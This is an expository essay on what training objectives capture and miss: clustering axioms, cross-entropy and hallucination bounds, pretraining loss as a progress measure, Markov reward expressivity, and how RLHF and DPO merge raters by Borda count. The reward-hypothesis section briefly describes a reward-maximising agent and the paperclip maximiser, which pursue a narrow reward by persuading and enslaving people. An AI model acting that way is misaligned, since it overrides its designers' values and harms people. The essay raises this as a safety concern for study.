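Consistency can also rule out a reasonable change of clustering. Suppose a rule puts waits of 1, 3, 5 and 7 minutes in one cluster and some much longer waits in another. If the four short waits change to 3, 3.1, 5 and 5.1 and the long ones move further away, the short waits now form two tight pairs. Three clusters may then be the better description, but consistency requires the rule to keep the original two. Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), avoided the problem by applying the conditions to a score for clusterings instead of a rule that picks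 one. In their version, tightening clusters and moving them apart must not lower the score of the existing clustering, though another clustering may overtake it. They showed that scores meeting all their conditions exist, which removes the contradiction, but there are many such scores to choose from.

Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon argued in *Clustering: Science or Art?* (2012) that researchers should judge a clustering by its end use. This seems right to me-

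 at least where the use is definite. If a hospital groups its patients to plan staffing, it can check whether the plans work. An exploratory study that groups patients in the hope of finding a new disease has no such test at first, and its authors need later evidence, such as different responses to treatment, before they can call the groups real.

### Matching a distribution

A density model gives every possible example a probability, and engineers can test it on examples it has not seen. Language models are density models for text. They need no labels because the next token serves as the answer, and their loss is the cross-entropy averaged over all the tokens. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this average is also called log-perplexity.

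If $p$ is the distribution of the text and $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, the expected loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log \hat p(x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

The first part, the entropy $H(p)$, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. A model therefore achieves the lowest loss by reproducing the distribution of the text exactly, the same property that makes log loss a proper scoring rule.

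With logarithms to base 2, the loss is also the average number of bits per token that an ideal compression code based on the model needs to store the text. Pretraining directly optimises a model's ability to encode data in as few bits as possible (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*).

The expected loss depends on how often each continuation occurs, not on whether it is true. Suppose 70% of the texts that discuss the eyesight of bats call them blind, and 30% correctly call them sighted. A model that gives these two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.61. A model that gives the true continuation 0.99 and the false one 0.01 has an expected loss of 3.23. The loss favours the truth when most writers are right, but only because the truth is then more common.

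Cross-entropy also does not measure usefulness. A model that gives the correct digit in a drug dose a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69, the same as it would for a comma. The loss does not distinguish text worth imitating from text that is merely frequent. If a tenth of the programs in a collection contain a certain bug, the best density model will write the bug a tenth of the time. Developers can change this by filtering the collection or training the model further, but then they are supplying a standard that cross-entropy lacks.

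Likelihood can be a poor measure even of how realistic a model's output is. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), by Lucas Theis, Aäron van den Oord and Matthias Bethge, shows this for image models. If a good model is mixed with noise so that 99% of the samples are noise, the mixture still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it. Its loss therefore rises by at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ per image, which is easy to miss when losses for whole images can run to thousands. Conversely, a model that stores its training images and reproduces them with a little blur has excellent samples but a terrible loss on new images.

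The same arithmetic works for text, where 4.61 spread over a document of 1,000 tokens is less than 0.005 per token. A language model built this way would be less useless than the image model, though, because it could tell from a user's prompt that the text was not noise, and the good component would then determine the output. The result shows that a low loss does not guarantee quality, but it does not show that the two usually diverge.

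### Why a well-trained model produces falsehoods

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that pretraining tends to produce errors even when all the training text is true. They focus mainly on hallucinations, which are confident, plausible falsehoods.

This is hard to prove because some models make no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives two examples: a model that always answers "I don't know", and one that recites random documents from an error-free collection. Both are poor density models, so any proof has to use the fact that pretraining pushes a model to match the distribution of the text.

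Kalai and colleagues do this by turning generation into a classification problem. They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors, drawn uniformly from $E$. To classify an item, they look at the probability the language model gives it. Above $1/|E|$ counts as "valid", and anything else counts as "error". The theorem states that

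$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The term $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test items the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

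To see how the terms fit together, suppose a model knows nothing about a group of people's birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each person. For every true statement there are 364 false ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is 1/364. Every statement's probability falls just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It is therefore wrong on the true half of the test, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No text lies above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or 99.73%, almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

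The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold adds only $1/(2|E|)$ to the misclassification rate, but the model produces it with probability greater than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. Below the threshold, each valid text has a model probability of at most $1/|E|$, so all of them together have at most $|V|/|E|$. When $\delta$ is small, the model produces texts from this region about as often as they occur in the training distribution, so any probability the region has beyond $|V|/|E|$ must fall on errors.

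Kalai and colleagues call $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration, in the weak sense that it involves only one threshold. They also explain why training should make it small. If we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor $s$ and then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $s$ has size $\delta$ at $s=1$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slight change in $s$ lowers the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change has not finished training. This kind of calibration requires no knowledge, as the birthday model shows.

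### Facts seen only once

A second theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem applies even to a model that perfectly remembers the people it has read about once. The singleton rate matters because it estimates the share of questions that will be about people the model has never read about, and on those questions the model can only guess or abstain. The idea behind this estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose ten training examples mention Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, so the estimated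 chance that the next question will be about somebody new is 20%.

Abstaining on every unfamiliar name would avoid the errors. But someone who writes down a birthday usually knows it, so a model that abstained that often would no longer match its training text, and $\delta$ would be large. The full bound makes the dependence explicit. With probability at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

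where $\mathrm{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$ and $N$ is the number of training examples. For birthdays the second term is 0.005. The third is 0.118 for a million examples and 0.015 for 100 million, so with $\delta = 0$ a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 8% in the first case and 18% in the second. The round figure of 20% is the limit for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this limit, so the bound is not merely pessimistic.

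The theorems assume an idealised setting in which the answers are random and independent of each other, each fact can be written in only one way, and users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic, and they expect more errors when it fails or when the training text contains falsehoods. Relaxing the assumption that the model is calibrated, however, can remove the errors altogether. The researchers say that a model ready for users should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense, so the theorems describe a model straight after pretraining. Whether the errors persist after that depends partly on how benchmarks grade uncertain answers.

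Rare facts do not account for every error either. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, as expected for facts that appear often, but they have often invented references to books and articles, which also tend to appear repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause there may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an older kind of model that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both beginnings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

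### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Cross-entropy has become a prominent way to track progress in AI, despite what it leaves out. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed it as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards, and published OpenAI's own record. According to overfeed.news (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

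Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

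The entropy of a fixed collection of text does not change, so the entire drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 comes from a smaller divergence between the model and the text. An ideal compression scheme using the model's predictions would need about 1.10 bits per token instead of 1.43. Nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code, so nobody can tell from these losses how far the models are from the best possible loss.

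These comparisons assume that the measurements are sound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. The held-out collection is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Recent models may also do better on a code test because they train on more code, without improving elsewhere. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, provides some evidence against this. The losses of publicly downloadable models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly.

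How a lower loss relates to a model's abilities is an empirical question. Raschka is struck by how well loss still tracks performance in practice, and the mathematical results came as OpenAI's loss fell. But loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train models to solve problems and act as assistants. According to overfeed.news, letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its loss either. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

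A model with a lower loss can even score lower on capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit on AI development. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the example of GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but a capability score of 137, against 149 for o3. GPT-4o has roughly the same loss as o3 but scored only 127, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

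Ivanov estimated how much progress the measure misses. Across 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on a general index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half the progress would have continued with loss held constant. The 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

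A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak either. Ivanov imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

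## Reinforcement learning: which goals a single reward can express

Pretraining scores a language model one token at a time, and the text supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the consequences of a series of actions, without being told which were right. Researchers call the program the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that measures its progress towards a goal.

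Suppose engineers train a self-driving taxi with a reward of −1 for each minute on the road and +10 for reaching the airport. The taxi's policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, or gives each possible action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

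The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a trip with rewards of −1, −1 and 10 has a return of $-1 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2$. If the taxi takes two minutes longer, the return falls to 3.1.

The taxi's reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the environment's current state and the action taken there, not on anything earlier. Markov rewards are standard in the field, and several of the limits below come from this restriction.

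### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

A taxi company also cares about safety and energy use, and it is not obvious that one number can cover everything. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in his 2004 reward hypothesis that we can describe any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of one numerical signal, the reward.

The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can represent, while *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, concerns the abilities an agent develops in pursuing any one of them. Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". To keep hunger down, for example, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff about the hiding places. The game-playing program AlphaZero got +1 for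 a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between, yet it discovered new openings in Go and learned to play safe when ahead. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities.

The reply *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects to the assumption that the reward is a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but weighted sums can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose three driving policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always gets 4 and one of the others gets at least 5, so no weighting favours the compromise. Tossing a coin between the two extreme policies would average (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both counts. The objection therefore matters only when a good average is not enough,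 for example because every trip has to be tolerable.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. An animal has to respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days, and food is worth more to it when it is hungry. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, share the doubts about single rewards but concede that animals' many drives do not refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, and the reward for food can depend on hunger if the state includes it.

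Neither argument much weakens "reward is enough" as a claim about abilities, and Vamplew and colleagues accept it for knowledge, learning and imitation. Their objection about safety is more serious. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects, and that learns to use tools, persuade people and even build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence that enslaves humanity to make paperclips. An agent could become highly intelligent by maximising a reward that leaves out most of what its designers care about. The reward hypothesis addresses whether the designers could have included those things in the reward.

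### Preferences that fit a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) answer this question in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by treating a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over histories, and a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The first four conditions in the table are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s as the basis for expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

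| Axiom | Requirement | A goal it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other | Pursuing justice and mercy with no common measure |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Following majority votes that run in a circle |
| Independence | If A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of C | As many trips as possible, with a cap on average incidents |
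| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety before speed, whatever the odds |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step | Always moving in the same direction |

Preferences satisfy the first four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. This function assigns one number to a whole history. The reward for each step could be the change in utility after that step, but calculating it may require remembering the entire history.

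The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Let the empty history have utility 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of a single step $t$ on its own. Compare a history $h$ with the empty one. The difference in utility between them is $u(h)$. With step $t$ in front of both, the difference becomes $u(t \cdot h) - r(t)$, and the axiom requires this to be $\gamma(t)$ times as large as before. Therefore

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

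Applying this equation to each step in turn gives a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues proved that the converse also holds, so a goal fits a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. They have also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The discount may differ from step to step. If it is always 1, the agent maximises total reward, and if it is a constant below 1, the agent maximises the usual discounted return.

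### What the axioms exclude

Completeness allows indifference but not incomparability. If planners are indifferent between two taxi schemes, a slightly lower fare for one should settle the choice. But if one scheme is fairer to poor districts and the other better protects passengers' privacy, planners may remain undecided even after a small fare cut. A reward cannot represent this indecision because it gives each scheme a number, and any small bonus breaks a tie between equal numbers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that anyone who writes a reward function has to treat all outcomes as comparable, including a walk on the beach and breakfast.

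A defender of completeness can answer that the taxi has to do something, so its behaviour will favour one option whatever its designers think. But the reward then contains a ranking nobody chose, and the designers might have preferred the system to ask them. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution violates completeness too, since there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. This argument is less convincing for agents, because each organism could still have complete preferences of its own.

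Transitivity is the easiest axiom to accept for one person, but a group can violate it even if each member's preferences satisfy it. If three people rank three routes as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can match all three majority preferences, because they form a cycle.

Bowling and colleagues show that a cap on an average violates independence. Suppose a company wants as many trips a day as possible, with no more than one hard-braking incident a day on average. Policy A makes 10 trips with 1 incident, and policy B makes 20 trips with 2 incidents, so only A is allowed. Policy C makes 8 trips with no incidents. If the company uses C on half of all days, using A on the other days gives an average of 9 trips and 0.5 incidents, while using B gives 14 trips and 1 incident. The combination with B is allowed and makes more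 trips, so the preference between A and B reverses. Hamidi and Deacon think many biological goals are of this kind, such as gathering food while keeping the risk of death within a limit.

Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose safety always comes before speed, and the possible outcomes are a safe fast trip, a safe slow trip and a crash. Continuity requires some gamble between the safe fast trip and the crash to be exactly as good as the safe slow trip. No such gamble exists, because any chance of a crash, however small, makes the gamble worse than the slow trip, and with no chance of a crash it is better.

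Designers can imitate a priority with a large penalty. If the penalty is 1,000,000 for a crash and 1 for each minute of travel, the taxi will accept a crash risk of up to one in 100,000 to save ten minutes. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never to zero. Many people would regard that as sensible, since a taxi that refused every risk could never drive. Continuity is therefore a real restriction only for someone who wants the taxi never to accept any added crash risk to save time.

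The temporal axiom excludes goals in which the value of an action depends on what came before. Suppose a robot moves twice and should go in the same direction both times, but its observations do not show its earlier move. For left-left to beat left-right, the reward for moving left must be higher than for moving right. But then right-left is at least as good as right-right, which contradicts the goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the same task for a robot on a grid, where no Markov reward makes exactly the four policies of always moving in one direction best.

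Such goals also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to search for a reward that made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets had no such reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other.

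Adding memory to the state often solves this problem. If the state includes the robot's previous direction, a Markov reward can be higher when the robot repeats it. Memory does not help with incomparable values or absolute priorities, so completeness and continuity are the more fundamental restrictions.

### Ranking policies by several rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, start from a practical case in which designers already have several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed, and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns. They proved that if a single Markov reward gives the same ranking of all policies, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too:

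$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

where $s$ is the state and $a$ is the action. Any rule that does not amount to a weighted sum therefore has no equivalent single reward.

Consider a taxi that drives carefully, one that drives fast, and one that chooses between the two at random. These are their expected returns, along with two ways of ranking them:

| Policy | Safety | Speed | Worst score | Scores of 6 or more |
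|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fast | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Under any single reward, the expected return of the coin toss is the average of the other two policies' returns, so the coin toss cannot rank above both or below both. But judging policies by their worst score puts the coin toss first, and counting how many scores reach a threshold of 6 puts it last. Maximising speed subject to a safety score of at least 5 also puts the coin toss first, because the careful policy is slower and the fast one is not allowed. A single reward cannot express strict priority either, for the reason given under continuity. Skalse and Abate list exceptions for each rule, but they are degenerate cases. For example, judging by the worst score reduces to one reward if the same score is always the lowest.

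The result extends a theorem about groups of people that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem supports adding up utilities for anyone who accepts these assumptions, but someone who wants to protect the worst-off member will reject one of them.

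None of this means that a machine cannot pursue such goals. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms that handle several rewards without first merging them.

### Risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate prove a similar limit for attitudes to risk. An agent that maximizes expected reward prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent caution with a concave utility function, such as the square root, in which each extra unit adds less than the one before. The certain 5 then has a utility of 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility of only 1.66. But if the agent has already collected 100, the gamble becomes the better choice, with an expected utility of 10.27 against 10.25. The right choice therefore depends on past rewards, which a Markov reward does not take into account.

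According to their theorem, if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Designers therefore cannot replace a reward with another whose return is the square root or logarithm of the original return. This qualifies the remark by Silver and colleagues that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. It can if the state includes the total reward collected so far, or in special environments where the state already reveals the whole history.

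Some caution is harder to accommodate. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a certain \$1 million over a lottery with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also choose a 10% chance of \$5 million over an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of \$1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in each option, so independence requires anyone who chooses the certain \$1 million to choose the 11% chance of \$1 million too. No utility function for the final amount of money fits both choices, with or without memory.

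Other instructions concern what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Under the instruction "You should always be able to return to the start", a taxi must keep enough charge to reach its depot, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. For a known environment, engineers can write an ordinary reward with the same effect by listing all the states from which return is possible and penalising the rest. But a new hill or a closed road changes the list, and apart from trivial cases no single reward works in every environment.

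Despite this limit, rewards can express a goal if each environment has a reward that fits it. But listing the safe states requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and engineers use reinforcement learning largely because they do not have that knowledge in advance.

### Making one policy optimal

All these limits concern rankings of policies. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, a Markov reward can make it the only optimal one. The reward is 0 for the policy's chosen action in each state and −1 for any other. This works even for a policy that puts safety strictly before speed.

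Skalse and Abate study rankings because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy. The reward therefore has to distinguish good but imperfect policies from bad ones, and the 0-or-−1 reward does this poorly. A taxi that takes a slightly longer street and a taxi that drives into a crowd both lose 1 point. To write such a reward, engineers would also have to already know the right action in every state, which would leave little for the agent to learn.

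Even this guarantee does not cover behaviour that needs to be random. The best way to play rock, paper, scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose each move with equal probability. No Markov reward makes that the only optimal policy, because if a mixture of the three moves is optimal, each move must also be optimal on its own.

### Merging raters into one reward

Nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer from a chatbot, so developers often learn the reward from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual method assumes that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

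$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

where $r$ is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and training fits the scores by minimising log loss. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model but makes the same assumption.

The formula gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent disagreement between raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer answer B by 5 units. B has the higher average utility, by $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$. But a comparison records only which answer a rater prefers, not how strongly. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

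If raters sometimes choose the answer they like less, their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are. When each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities, those who prefer A by 1 unit choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 5 almost always choose B. A then wins just 44% of the comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. But this correction is limited because the probability of choosing an answer cannot exceed 100%, however strong the preference. If the majority prefers A by 3 units and the minority prefers B by 6, B still has the higher average utility, yet A wins 57% of the comparisons.

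Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

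With more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer. When the log loss is at its minimum, the scores satisfy, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b} \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. (The full proof adds a small term to keep the scores finite.) The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and it rises with $a$'s score. The right side is the actual number, so answers that win more often get higher scores.

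Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose three raters rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. An answer gets one point each time a rater places it above another answer, so B gets 8 points and A gets 7. If the two raters who prefer A falsely report the ranking A, C, B, then B falls to 6 points and A wins.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that the result can also depend on which answers the developers happen to sample. In one of their examples, one type of user gives three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average utility. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, DPO ranks the second answer highest, but at 4% it ranks the first highest. More data would not help, because the example already assumes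 unlimited data.

Borda count can also favour answers that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so Borda count ranks them first.

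To see whether this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it second or third, while average utility put "not at all likely" first. A modest change in how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. Real disagreements can therefore produce these effects, but the survey does not show how often they affect deployed chatbots.

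A different algorithm cannot solve the problem with the same data. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, the comparisons in the 60–40 example are the same whether the minority prefers B by 5 units or by 1, but average utility favours B in the first case and A in the second. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of how people choose, showing that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons.

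Average utility is a contestable standard because it assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everyone. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a unit depends on how consistently a person chooses, so a consistent rater is treated as having stronger preferences than an inconsistent one. Shirali and colleagues defend the average on the ground that comparisons reveal only differences in utility. Adding 10 to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, but it can change who counts as worst off. It cannot change which answer has the highest average, and Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums have this kind of stability.

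Knowing something about the raters helps. An even split between two answers could mean that everybody is indifferent or that there are two opposed camps. Two comparisons by the same person begin to distinguish these cases, and Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO approximately. If every type of user judges every comparison, they can recover the best policy exactly, but their method uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no direct training method like DPO can use the others without losing this guarantee. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more resources. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also criticise the reliance on comparisons between two answers, and assert "the necessity of ternary preferences" in their subtitle.

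The same merging can occur even when all the raters agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues examined a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model is not given the standard used for each pair, so it merges the two standards by Borda count, as if they were two groups of voters. The researchers instead trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. The range was wide where the two standards conflicted. When prompts were designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, penalising answers with a wide range made the model much less likely to prefer harmful answers.

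## How optimising one criterion worsens or ignores the others

Training may ignore a criterion that the objective leaves out. Many models reach the same score while differing in other ways, and the objective does not favour any of them. Training may also make the missing criterion worse, because it and the scored criterion compete for something limited, such as screen space or a worker's time. Developers can often improve an ignored criterion without losing accuracy, but when criteria compete, they have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

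### Models that tie on accuracy

Early in an epidemic, very different diseases can produce the same case numbers. In a standard model, each patient infects $\beta$ people a day for an average of $D$ days, and cases at first grow at a daily rate of $\beta - 1/D$. If cases are growing at 10% a day, each patient might be infecting 0.6 people a day for 2 days, or 0.15 people a day for 20 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 1.5% in the first version and about 30% in the second.

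In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) fitted this kind of model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with about the same loss on new data from the training population. Epidemiologists deal with the problem by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

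The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the starting parameters. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

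The fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% is a separate problem from underspecification, since it affected every copy. Underspecification appears as differences in accuracy between copies. A larger network trained on far more images did better on average, with 86.2% on ordinary images and 55.5% on pixelated ones, but its copies still varied much more on some kinds of damaged image than on clean ones.

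Models that tie on accuracy can also differ in fairness and calibration. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. On sentences designed to detect stereotypes, the versions differed in how closely their associations between gender and profession followed American employment statistics, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. A version's accuracy barely predicted where it fell in that range. In another test, two networks for detecting eye disease had nearly identical calibration on photographs from the four camera types used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

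Their evidence on skin disease is weaker. Ten classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but chance could easily explain the variation for three of the four types they tested. The p-value for the fourth was 0.03, which is weak evidence given that they ran four tests.

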